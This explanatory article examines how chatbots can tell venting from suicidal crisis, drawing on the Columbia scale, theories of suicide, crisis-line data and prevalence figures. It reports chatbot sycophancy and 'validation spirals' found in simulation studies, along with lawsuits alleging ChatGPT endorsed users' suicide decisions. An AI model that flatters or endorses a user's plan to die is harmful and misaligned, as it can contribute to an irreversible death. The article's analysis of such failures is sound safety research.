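# Telling venting from crisis in chatbot conversations, and why the same supportive reply can help one user and harm another

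## What is the difference between venting and a crisis?

Venting is expressing distress in order to be heard or to feel relief, with no intention of acting on it. A crisis is a state in which a person may soon seriously harm themselves or others. People bring both to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they may use the same words in either case. The difference matters because a crisis can end in an irreversible act, usually suicide and occasionally violence against someone else. Most of the clinical vocabulary for telling the two apart comes from the study of suicide.

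Two hypothetical users send a chatbot the same message: "I can't do this anymore. I'm so tired." User A has had another job application rejected and wants to complain about it. User B has spent the week putting their affairs in order and has told nobody why. Later, B writes that everything is settled and they feel calm.

A and B differ in what they did during the week and in what they mean to do next, but neither appears in the message they both sent. B's later message is even harder to interpret because it expresses no distress, and a reader who saw only that line might take it for good news. How much pain a message expresses is therefore a poor guide to how much danger its writer is in. Clinicians faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and they deal with it by asking separately about thoughts, intentions and actions.

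### Thoughts, intent, plans and preparation

Suicidal ideation can be passive, meaning a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, or active, meaning they think about killing themselves. Intent means they intend, at least to some degree, to act on those thoughts. Planning means they have decided on a method, a time or preparations.

These terms match the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale fairly well. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Pittsburgh developed this structured interview, at first for clinical trials. The interviewer asks a short series of questions, places the person's most severe thoughts on one of five levels, and records actions in a separate part of the form. The definitions in the table below follow the full interview in the County of Monterey's *Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) Full Lifetime & Recent*.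 The last column comes from Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), a short screening version for outpatient clinics that pairs each answer with a possible response.

| Level | What the person reports | Usual term | Possible response in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Passive ideation | Referral to mental health care |
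| 2 | Thoughts of killing themselves, with no method, intent or plan | Active ideation | Referral |
| 3 | Thoughts that include at least one method, with no specific plan and no intent to act | Active ideation | Referral |
| 4 | Active thoughts and some intent to act on them, with no specific plan | Intent | Consultation and safety precautions |
| 5 | A plan, fully or partly worked out, and some intent to carry it out | Planning with intent | Consultation and safety precautions |
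| Separate item | Steps already taken towards an attempt or towards being dead | Preparatory behaviour | Consultation and safety precautions |

Clinicians change their response at the fourth level, the first to involve intent. A person at the third level may have thought about suicide in some detail and still be sure they would never go through with it.

There is some evidence for drawing the line there. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) first tested the instrument in three groups of patients, one of which was 124 adolescents with a recent attempt or interrupted attempt. In that group, those whose worst suicidal thoughts had reached either of the top two levels had higher odds of attempting suicide during the study, which ran for about six months. An older questionnaire, the Scale for Suicide Ideation, did not predict attempts in the same group. But the sample was small,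 and only 83 of the 124 came to the assessment at week 24. Because all of them had a recent attempt or interrupted attempt, the result also doesn't show how well the same line would sort chatbot users, most of whom have no such history.

On the form, preparatory behaviour covers "anything beyond a verbalization or thought", such as giving possessions away or writing a note. User B's week counts as preparatory behaviour if B was putting things in order because they expected to die. Whether it counts depends on the purpose, because someone facing an operation or leaving for a year abroad might spend the week in much the same way.

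In the short version, a person who says they have no thoughts of suicide skips the questions on method, intent and plan. The interviewer still asks whether they have done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life, because someone who denies the thoughts may still have taken steps. On the full form, an interviewer judging whether a past act was a suicide attempt may also infer intent from the act itself, even if the person denies it.

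The full form also includes ratings of how strong the thoughts are. According to its notes, risk is generally higher when the thoughts come often, last long and are hard to control, when little deters the person from acting, and when the reason for the thoughts is to stop the pain. Two people on the same level can therefore differ considerably in risk.

The 2009 version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2009) carries a notice that it is for people with training, and that whether ideation or behaviour is present depends in the end on the judgment of the person administering it. Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan call the scale conceptually flawed because its category titles, definitions and questions do not match one another, and because people can interpret its wording differently. The US Food and Drug Administration had made it the preferred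 instrument in 2012, so these ambiguities have probably spread widely. The scale is still useful as a vocabulary, but its levels record answers to direct questions, and neither A nor B has answered any.

### Why acting needs its own explanation

In 2005, the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed that the wish to die and the ability to act on it have separate causes. Researchers had traditionally placed suicidal thoughts and behavior on a single scale, from passive thoughts to an attempt. This implied that a person in more pain was closer to an attempt, and that a very unhappy message was a sign of high risk.

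*The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte, Joiner and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the most dangerous form of suicidal desire arises when a person feels that they belong nowhere and are a burden on others, and sees no hope of either changing. Acting on that desire also requires a capability that people acquire when repeated painful or frightening experiences gradually wear down their natural fear of pain and death. According to the theory, only the small group of people with both the desire and the capability are at risk of a serious attempt.

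Their review of earlier studies gives some support for separating desire from capability. Depression greatly raises the risk of suicidal thoughts, but among people who have those thoughts, it does not further raise the risk of an attempt. Disorders that involve agitation or poor impulse control do predict the step from thinking to a non-fatal attempt. In an older study they cite, people who had seriously considered suicide without attempting it reported more fear of suicide than people who had attempted it. So the hopelessness and exhaustion that A and B both express are some evidence of desire but rather weak evidence of capability.

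Klonsky and May (2015), in *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, kept Joiner's division and changed what goes into it. Their account runs as follows:

1. Ideation begins when a person is in pain, usually psychological pain, and has no hope that it will ease. Pain with hope does not produce it, and neither does hopelessness in a life that is otherwise comfortable.
2. Ideation stays moderate as long as the person's connection to life is greater than their pain. The connection may be to other people, but a job, a project or a sense of purpose will also do. When pain outweighs connection, the person actively wants to die.
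3. A person with that desire makes an attempt only if they have the capacity. Part of this is dispositional, such as a low sensitivity to pain, and part is acquired in Joiner's sense. A third part is practical, and consists of knowing about a means and having access to it.

Klonsky and May tested the theory using questionnaires from 910 American adults recruited online, including extra people with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. All three kinds of capacity were associated with having attempted suicide, even after accounting for current and past suicidal thoughts. This fits the theory, but the design cannot show whether the capacity or the attempt came first. The theory implies that an attempt, because it is painful and frightening, should leave a person less afraid.

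These theories place the break between thinking about suicide and attempting it, and planning falls partly on each side. Klonsky and May put people who had planned but never attempted in the same group as people who had only thought about suicide. The case for treating planning as a change in kind is more indirect. A person who chooses a means and makes sure of having it has increased their practical capacity, which belongs to the third step. Rory O'Connor's integrated motivational-volitional model, a related theory, lists planning among the factors that explain whether people act on their thoughts. Thinking about suicide more often than last month is an increase in what was already there, but starting to plan adds something new that extra pain alone would not have supplied.

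The distinction between thinking about suicide and attempting it has held up better than any one theory built on it. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, pooled a decade of studies and found that the combinations of factors that Joiner's theory emphasizes had only modest effects, and that other combinations of the same factors predicted risk about as well. The distinction itself is still standard. *When Losses Matter More*, a recent paper on evaluating suicide risk, starts from it and notes that factors closely tied to ideation, such as depression and hopelessness, often do little to distinguish people who attempt suicide from those who only think about it.

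### How many people with suicidal thoughts attempt suicide

Most people who have serious thoughts of suicide do not attempt it within the year. The best recent American figures come from a yearly government survey of more than 60,000 people, run by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). SAMHSA (2026) estimates that in 2025, 13.9 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted it. If everyone who made an attempt had also had serious thoughts, about one in six people with such thoughts attempted suicide that year. Fewer than half of those who made a plan attempted suicide, and the share is lower still if some of the 2.3 million acted without a plan.

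Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, a larger share of those with serious thoughts of suicide also plan or attempt it. About 2.6 million had serious thoughts, 1.3 million made a plan and 738,000, more than a quarter of those with serious thoughts, attempted suicide.

Studies that cover a whole lifetime find higher shares than the adult figure. A longer period includes more attempts, since someone who only thinks about suicide one year may attempt it in another. Klonsky and May cite a worldwide survey in which, for every person who had attempted suicide, two or three had seriously considered it without attempting it, so between a quarter and a third of the whole group had made an attempt. For young people, the systematic review *Exploring risk and protective factors which distinguish suicidal and self-harm behaviours* gives about a third, but that figure also counts people who thought of harming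 themselves without wanting to die and then did so.

Klonsky and May quote an estimate of roughly 25 suicide attempts for each death. A system that treated every mention of suicidal thoughts as a sign of an imminent attempt would be wrong about most of the people it flagged, and the theories give no reason to expect that looking for the most despairing messages would identify the people who are about to make an attempt.

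### Where venting and crisis overlap

Users A and B don't divide neatly into safe and in danger. A is complaining about a job hunt, and Van Orden and colleagues list unemployment among the risk factors for suicide with the strongest support. They suggest that it raises the risk when it leads people to see themselves as a burden. If A writes that the family would manage better without them, the message is still a complaint about the job hunt, and A may still want only to be heard, but the message is also close to the first level of the Columbia scale.

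Venting is defined by having no intention of acting, but people are not always sure what they intend. The Columbia form allows for this when it classes a past act as an attempt: "Intent does not have to be 100%." A person may want sympathy and also want to die, and be unable to say how much they want each. Someone with a suicide plan may also spend an evening sincerely complaining about their boss and feel a little better, but still have the plan.

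People also move between venting and crisis, sometimes within hours. Van Orden and colleagues describe the feelings of not belonging and of being a burden as rising and falling with mood and with what other people do. The full Columbia interview includes a rating of how long suicidal thoughts last, from a few seconds or minutes to more than eight hours. Suppose that A logs off at seven feeling better, quarrels with a partner at ten and comes back to the chatbot at midnight. A reader who labelled A as venting at seven was right, but the label may no longer apply at midnight.

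Crisis services see the same mixture. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service in the western United States whose counsellors rate the suicide risk of each conversation. Although everyone in the study had contacted a crisis service, the counsellors rated 85.3% of the conversations as lower risk, 9.25% as moderate risk and 3.47% as high risk. They made an emergency referral in 1.95%.

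The ratings were not clear-cut. Broadbent and colleagues had trained a program to sort the conversations by risk, and four reviewers reread 32 that the program had rated as lower risk than the counsellors had. The reviewers agreed with the program in 46.9% of them. Suicide had come up in three quarters of the 32, but in 62.5% the client's original problem had been at least partly resolved by the end. Because the reviewers reread only cases of disagreement, these results can't show how often counsellors err in general. They do show that trained people can read a whole conversation and still disagree about its level of risk, and their answer may depend on whether they give more weight to how it began or how it ended.

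### How many chatbot users this concerns

The most direct estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also reports that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The share of messages is lower, even though that category is wider and includes implicit signs and thoughts without intent, because even a person in serious trouble sends many messages about other things.

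Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts 0.15% of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week at 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, that would be at least 1.35 million people a week. The weekly figure can't be compared directly with SAMHSA's yearly ones, because some people will be counted in many weeks and others only once, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell in what proportion.

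False alarms may also inflate the estimate. OpenAI used an automated system to flag conversations, and it explains in a footnote that catching a useful share of the dangerous ones means tolerating some false alarms, in which the system treats users who are not in crisis as at risk. Because such conversations are rare, even a small error rate could greatly change the estimate, which is 15 users in every 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the users who were not in crisis, that would produce about 10 of the 15. OpenAI gives no error rate for the flagging, so the real number of false alarms could be much smaller than this, or larger.

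The count can also be too low because it covers only explicit indicators. A user who, like B, says only that they are tired and later that everything is settled would not be counted. OpenAI says these conversations are difficult to detect and measure, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

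## Why can the same supportive reply help one user and harm another?

User A and User B sent the same message, so a chatbot with no other information will send them the same reply, probably a warm one. The argument that this reply helps A and endangers B has three steps. First, comfort gives relief and company to someone who is venting, even when it does nothing about the cause. Second, the same comforting words can amount to agreement with what a person believes or has decided, which does little harm if A has decided to stop applying for jobs this week but is dangerous if B has decided to die. Third, if B acts on that decision, the chatbot has no chance to correct its reply. Researchers have tested the first step in experiments. The evidence for the second comes mostly from simulations and lawsuits, and the evidence for the third from people who survived.

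### What comfort does for someone who is venting

The psychologist Bernard Rimé and his colleagues found that people discuss 80 to 95% of emotional events with someone else, usually soon afterwards and often several times. Most people also believe that talking about an upsetting event makes it less upsetting. Nils and Rimé (2012) call this the venting hypothesis in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, but the earlier studies they review give it little support. People were still about as upset by events they had talked about as by events they had kept secret. People who described a painful memory to an experimenter recovered no better than people in comparison groups, but they said the conversation had done them good.

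Rimé argues that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event. Retelling the story brings back the same interpretation and the same emotion. A sympathetic listener can soothe the distress for a while, but the event can still upset the person until they see it differently. If this is right, the effect of venting should depend on what the listener does.

Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 young adults, each of whom came to the laboratory with a psychology student they knew well, usually a close friend. The participant watched a short, distressing film about human cruelty and then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. On the researchers' instructions, some students were warm and sympathetic, and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful view of the film, for instance by pointing out that such footage had led to arrests and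 stricter laws. Two days later the participants watched the film again.

| How the listener behaved | Upset after the talk (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness to listener after the talk (1–7) | Benefit reported two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Comforting only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
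| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Right after the conversation, participants with a comforting listener were more upset than those with a neutral one, but they also felt closer to the listener and less lonely. Two days later, the researchers could no longer detect any of these differences. Even so, the comforted participants tended to say the conversation had helped them more, though this difference could be due to chance. Only reframing made people less upset, and it still did when they saw the film again.

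The experiment shows that feeling helped is different from recovering, but it may make reframing look easier than it is. The film was about other people's suffering, and the listeners had true, encouraging facts to share about it. A friend of User A, who has just had another rejection, may have nothing comparable to say. Nils and Rimé also point out that people who have just been through something upsetting mostly want comfort and are not ready to change their view of it, so they suggest offering comfort first and reframing later.

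*Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) reports that several later studies found the same pattern. Listeners usually assume that the speaker wants sympathy, which may be why so many conversations bring people closer without resolving anything. The review also describes a study that followed women who had reported a distressing event. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. The amount they talked at one point predicted the amount they talked at the next, but their degree of recovery predicted very little. Rimé and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the way the women talked was prolonging their distress.

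Psychologists call one such way of talking co-rumination. Rose (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Co‐Rumination*, describes it as excessive talk about problems, in which two people repeatedly discuss the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on how bad they feel. In the research, which is mostly on adolescent friends, those who co-ruminate more tend to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A chatbot seems an easy partner for this kind of talk because it is available all night and doesn't get bored and change the subject.

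It is much less certain whether co-rumination causes depression. *More benefits than costs* (2026) followed 510 Dutch adolescents over four rounds of questionnaires. Those who generally co-ruminated more were also more depressed, but when an adolescent co-ruminated more than usual, their depressive symptoms did not rise then or later. Unhappy adolescents may have more problems to talk about. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017) even found an apparent benefit among very socially anxious adolescents, for whom co-rumination with online friends weakened the link between anxiety and later depression.

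Averages may hide opposite effects in different people. In *Modeling heterogeneity in the simultaneous emotional costs* (2021), some adolescents experienced only the harms of co-rumination and others only the benefits. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports a similar split for ordinary support. In pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, more support was associated with a further rise in symptoms over time, while in other pairs it was associated with a fall. This is close to the claim that the same reply can help one user and harm another, but it is a correlation, and friends in the two kinds of pairs may have said different things to each other.

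Research on anger is also often used to argue against venting, but it is less relevant to conversation than people often suppose. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation and relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. Activities that raise arousal, such as jogging or hitting a bag, had almost no effect on average. None of these arousing activities involved telling a listener what was wrong, so the findings are evidence against the idea that anger is a pressure people need to let out, but they don't show that complaining to a sympathetic chatbot is useless.

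The few experiments with chatbots are more encouraging. Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, had 150 people vent once to a chatbot and once in a written journal, a week apart. The chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than the journal did, but it did not make people feel more socially supported. According to Singapore Management University, where the researchers work, each chatbot session lasted ten minutes, and the chatbot had no clear advantage for sadness or stress. This matters because tiredness and despair are closer to sadness than to anger. Hu (2026) followed up with 279 people in *Emotional Support through AI*, telling some that they were talking to a human although an AI wrote all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell about equally in both groups.

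These results seem to conflict with those of Nils and Rimé, whose comforted participants felt worse at first, but the two studies made different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a journal, and a chatbot may offer advice or another point of view along with its sympathy. Neither experiment tested whether the original problem still hurt some days later. A warm reply will therefore probably improve User A's evening and perhaps do little more, though that is still worthwhile and may be all A asked for.

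### How comfort turns into agreement

A distressed message can contain a feeling, a belief and a decision. "I'm exhausted" expresses a feeling, "Nothing is ever going to change" is a belief about the future, and "I've decided to stop" announces a decision. Validation means telling the person that their feeling makes sense. Agreeing with the belief or the decision goes beyond validation, because it endorses a conclusion that may be false or a choice that may be terrible.

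Everyday language makes it easy to confuse acknowledging a feeling with agreeing with a belief. A person who writes "I feel like nothing will ever change" is making a prediction, even though they use the word "feel". If the chatbot replies that it is understandable to feel that way, the person can take this as agreement with the prediction, though the reply may have been meant to acknowledge their misery.

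Suppose the chatbot replies to both users: "That sounds exhausting. You've been carrying this for a long time, and it makes sense that you want it to stop. You're allowed to put it down." A takes "it" to mean the job hunt, so the chatbot has acknowledged a bad week and suggested a rest, much as a kind friend would. For B, "it" means being alive. The first sentence is still harmless, and may be the first sympathy B has had all week. But in the second sentence the chatbot tells B that wanting to die makes sense, and in the third it gives B permission to die.

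The difference is greater when B later writes that everything is settled and they feel calm. A might write the same thing after deciding to take a month off from applications. A would be pleased to read "I'm glad you've found some peace. You sound very clear about what you need", but the same reply would praise B for having finished planning.

A supportive reply can reinforce despair without anyone intending it. Counsellors learn to listen reflectively, which means repeating what a person has said in slightly different words, so that the person feels understood and can hear their own thoughts. But someone who is considering suicide often says two things at once, for example that they can't go on and that they worry about what it would do to their sister. A listener can't reflect everything. If the reply mentions only the pain, the person's next message will probably be about the pain too,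 and not about the sister. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are in two minds about changing, the counsellor deliberately draws out and reflects the person's own reasons for change, on the theory that people become more committed to what they hear themselves say. A chatbot that reflects only despair may strengthen that despair in the same way.

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users more than the facts justify, adds to the problem. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like agreement. A sycophantic reply to B treats a conclusion B reached in despair as an insight.

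Praising a person for being calm or resolved can weaken their remaining doubt, which may be what keeps them alive. Telling B that they sound clear and strong makes that doubt look like weakness. It may also make B reluctant to reverse the decision in front of the only listener who has praised it.

Klonsky and May's three-step theory gives a reason to think such replies matter. In the theory, hopelessness feeds suicidal thoughts, while connection to others holds back the wish to die. A warm reply that agrees nothing will change adds to both, so it could push a person toward suicidal thoughts and away from them at the same time. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, the sense of closeness had faded within two days, although the listeners were people the participants already knew, and results with a chatbot may differ.

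Researchers have rated models' replies, simulated users, or studied cases that reached the courts, because they can't ethically test replies they expect to be harmful on suicidal people.

### What ratings and simulations show

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured comfort and agreement separately. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice. Two other AI models then scored each reply separately on how far it soothed the person, how far it offered a different way of seeing things, and how far it endorsed the person's own account of what had happened and who was to blame. Soothing and endorsement were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04), so you can predict very little about how much a reply agrees with someone from how comforting it is.

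Replies to people who were venting contained more comfort than replies to people who wanted advice, and also more endorsement, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Some of that difference remained after Chi and colleagues controlled for the length, topic and mood of the posts. Someone who vents asks the model few questions, and agreeing is an easy way to respond.

Ordinary readers often missed endorsement even when the researchers asked them to look for it, noticing only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The sample is small, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. Chi and colleagues also looked only at first replies to everyday complaints and did not measure how the replies affected anyone. Their results make it plausible that a user in B's position would mistake endorsement for kindness, and that a company relying on user ratings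 would too.

In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) looked at longer conversations. They had one language model play patients with conditions such as depression or suicidal thoughts and talk to three small open-source mental health chatbots. A search program tried different ways for the simulated patient to continue, such as asking for validation, resisting or disclosing a crisis, and kept following the ones that led to trouble. An automated detector labelled the failures.

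The search found 67 distinct failure paths, meaning conversations that went wrong in different ways. The largest group was the 19 validation spirals, in which the chatbot keeps confirming negative thoughts and never offers another view or a way of coping. In another 15, the chatbot failed to respond to a growing crisis. The remaining 33 included cases where the chatbot's sympathy became mechanical, where it encouraged too much intimacy, and where it gave harmful advice.

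In one sample conversation, the simulated patient begins by feeling down. By the fifth exchange they think everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot answers that feelings of being a burden are painful and understandable. By the twelfth the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot tells them that their exhaustion is valid. The chatbot never agrees outright that the patient is a burden, but it also never questions that belief or asks what the patient means by not continuing. Sympathy alone was a poor response here, because Van Orden and colleagues count the feeling of being a burden among the main sources of suicidal desire.

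Chandra and colleagues showed transcripts to three mental health practitioners. All three found the validation spirals concerning and rated their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. One said that venting without reframing amounts to "practicing hopelessness". The pattern also appeared in five of the six models in a wider test.

It is harder to say that validation made the simulated patients worse. The search rewarded failures, and the patient could express more distress as one of its moves, so the patients may have got worse because the search steered them there. The researchers had also set up the patient model so that an empathic reply lowered its distress. The simulations do show that these chatbots kept validating while the patient deteriorated. The count of 19 is approximate, because in a separate check about 73% of the conversations that the detector labelled as validation spirals really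 were. At that rate, about five of the 19 would be mistakes. And because the program was looking for failures, 19 out of 67 is not an estimate of how common validation spirals are among real users.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation with four models, including GPT-5. They generated 2,160 variations on 18 reported cases in which people had come to serious harm after talking to chatbots. An AI judge rated about 37% of the replies as making harm more likely and about 53% as making it less likely. The 37% figure may not apply to ordinary conversations, because the scenarios were modelled on severe cases and the simulated users got steadily worse. The judge also saw each reply without the conversation before it, so it could have missed a validation spiral in which each reply looked kind on its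 own.

### The Shamblin lawsuit

Zane Shamblin, a Texas A&M University graduate, died by suicide at 23. He had begun using ChatGPT in October 2023 to help with his studies, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents his family. His parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarises their complaint as alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o.

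Tech Justice Law, which also represents the family, alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions until he died. It says OpenAI designed the model to keep track of past conversations, mirror users' emotions, respond with affection and ask follow-up questions that prolonged the exchange. The parents are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter.

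IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* describes transcripts in which Shamblin wrote about his wish to die and said goodbye. In his last hours the chatbot reportedly asked "You ready?" and kept replying after he wrote "adios". If the report is accurate, the chatbot's question treated his decision as made and only the timing as open. OpenAI told CBS News that it extended its deepest sympathies to the family and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise and respond to signs of mental distress.

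A man who survived a suicide attempt makes a similar allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o told Lines on the day of his attempt, "You've made your choice", and that this was his moment to let go of what was weighing him down. The alleged reply clearly endorses his decision.

These are allegations, and the lawyers who bring a case choose which lines to quote. A few lines can't show how often the chatbot urged someone to get help, or whether a person would have made the attempt without the chatbot. The alleged replies are also much more extreme than those in TherapyProbe, where the chatbots mostly failed by not challenging a hopeless belief. If the allegations are true, a supportive chatbot can fail by agreeing with a user as well as by never disagreeing. Never disagreeing is less likely to lead to a lawsuit because no single line stands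 out.

### Why a mistake with User B may be final

The same mistaken reply can look equally minor in two transcripts but do far more harm to B, who is in crisis, than to A, who is venting. If the chatbot misreads A, A can say so in the next message. A might be annoyed, or might take the advice to rest and miss a deadline, but can recover from either. B may die after a bad reply without sending another message.

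Acute suicidal crises are often short, and the evidence is that most people who survive one do not go on to die by suicide. A bad reply during a crisis could therefore contribute to a death that might otherwise never have happened.

Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients who had come to a psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide in that episode and making the attempt. The figure depends on what patients remembered soon after a terrible experience and on what they counted as the first thought, since many had probably thought about suicide at other times. The study also included only people who had survived.

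User B doesn't fit this picture very well. B has been preparing for a week, and Deisenhammer and colleagues found that patients who took longer had been more intent on dying. So the evidence on sudden crises is a good reason to delay someone acting on impulse, but a weaker reason to expect B to feel differently in an hour.

Richard Seiden's 1978 study, *Where Are They Now?*, covers a much longer period. It traced 515 people stopped from attempting suicide at one site between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The result counts strongly against the idea that someone who is stopped will simply find another way, but it doesn't show what would happen to everyone. People who let others stop them, or who hesitated long enough for someone to notice, may have been less determined than those who died. Some will have had treatment or family help afterwards, so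 the study doesn't show that delay alone saved them.

Later reviews covering far more people found a similar pattern. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves, and found that between 0.5 and 2% had died by suicide after a year and more than 5% after nine years. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014) estimated that 1.6% had died by suicide after one year and 3.9% after five, while about 16% harmed themselves again nonfatally within a year. These rates are many times higher than in the general population, so people can still be in danger after surviving a crisis. Even so, the great majority were still alive years later. Both reviews include people who harmed themselves without wanting to die, which probably makes the outlook after a serious suicide attempt seem better than it is.

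These studies all begin with people who survived an attempt. Bostwick and colleagues (2016) instead counted all 1,490 people in one American county who made a first attempt that came to medical attention, including those who died. Fewer than 3% of those who survived the first attempt later died by suicide, which supports the hopeful finding about survivors. But of the 81 people who died by suicide during the study, more than half (48) died at the first attempt.

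### The argument for delay

Economists use the term option value for what a person gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Someone who dies today can't choose again tomorrow. Suppose *p* is the chance that a person who waits will come to want to live, *V* is what the rest of that life would be worth to them, and *c* is the harm of the suffering they go through while they wait. Waiting is the better choice whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Even if *p* were only one in ten, waiting a day would be better as long as *V* was more than ten times *c*.

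A person in despair will estimate *p* as close to zero, which is more or less what hopelessness means. The follow-up studies suggest that this estimate is usually much too low. They record whether people stayed alive, not whether they were glad to be, so they don't measure *p* directly, but most of the survivors probably didn't spend decades still wanting to die.

Someone who has suffered for years can fairly answer that they have already waited, and that by the same argument they should wait again every day, forever. The argument for waiting depends on the chance that something will change. It is weaker when there is little left to learn, which is one reason people disagree so much about assisted dying in terminal illness. It is strongest in an acute crisis, when a person's judgment may change greatly within days or even hours.

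A chatbot only has to avoid shortening the time in which B might change their mind or someone else might find out. Praising a settled plan shortens that time, and so does asking a question that assumes the plan will go ahead. The chatbot can't determine whether B's view of the future is right, and it doesn't have to persuade B that life will be good.

Killing another person is as final as suicide. Other acts are only partly final: someone who resigns, ends a marriage, stops a treatment or sends an accusation to the whole family may be able to undo some of the damage. The case for delay also applies to these last acts, but more weakly, because people often have good reasons for them and can usually recover from a mistake. A chatbot that tried to slow down every resignation would be tiresome and often wrong.

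### Whether warmth is the problem

Being colder with anyone who sounds desperate also does harm. Rimé and colleagues report that people who suppress their emotions have more personal and social problems than people who express them. In Nils and Rimé's study, people with neutral listeners felt lonelier, and two days later those who had received neither comfort nor reframing were about as upset as those who had received only comfort. B has told nobody about the past week, and a stiff reply might keep B from telling the chatbot.

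A reply can also be warmer without endorsing more. When Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a licensed therapist, its replies were more soothing than with no instructions, and they also offered more alternative views and endorsed less. When they told it to answer as a close friend, its replies were again more soothing, but they endorsed more and reframed less. The difference in endorsement between the friend and the therapist was largest for people who were venting. Readers rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, even though the therapist endorsed less. Nils and Rimé's results are consistent with this. Participants whose listeners both comforted them and offered reframing felt about as close to their listeners as participants who were only comforted, and were less upset.

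Neither study involved people in danger, and a chatbot can also reframe too soon. Chandra and colleagues list premature reassurance and premature problem-solving among the failures they found. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may hear a cheerful alternative view as a refusal to listen. So the chatbot has reason to comfort both A and B first, in words that validate the feeling but not the plan. It also has to find out fairly soon what "it" refers to, because that determines what the chatbot is agreeing with.

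## How well can anyone predict who is about to act?

A chatbot could answer both A and B well if it knew which of them was about to act. Clinicians have wanted to know this about their patients since at least the 1950s, but they still predict suicide poorly, even though they can interview a patient at length and read the medical record. One reason is that the known warning signs are weak. The other is that very few people attempt suicide in any given week, so even an accurate test will mostly flag people who were not going to.

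### Risk factors and clinical judgment

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Each study followed people over time to see whether factors such as a diagnosis or a past attempt predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or death. No category of risk factor predicted these outcomes much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years. But the studies rarely tested several factors together, and they lasted nearly ten years on average. They therefore provide little evidence about how well a clinician who weighs many signs at once can predict whether someone will act that night.

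Combining risk factors improves prediction somewhat. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had used at least two factors to identify a high-risk group. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. But about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the suicides were among patients in the lower-risk groups, because those groups contained far more people.

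These figures may understate how good the labels were, because staff may have prevented some deaths by giving high-risk patients extra care. But Large and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Results varied greatly between studies, and none looked at deaths over a period shorter than a month.

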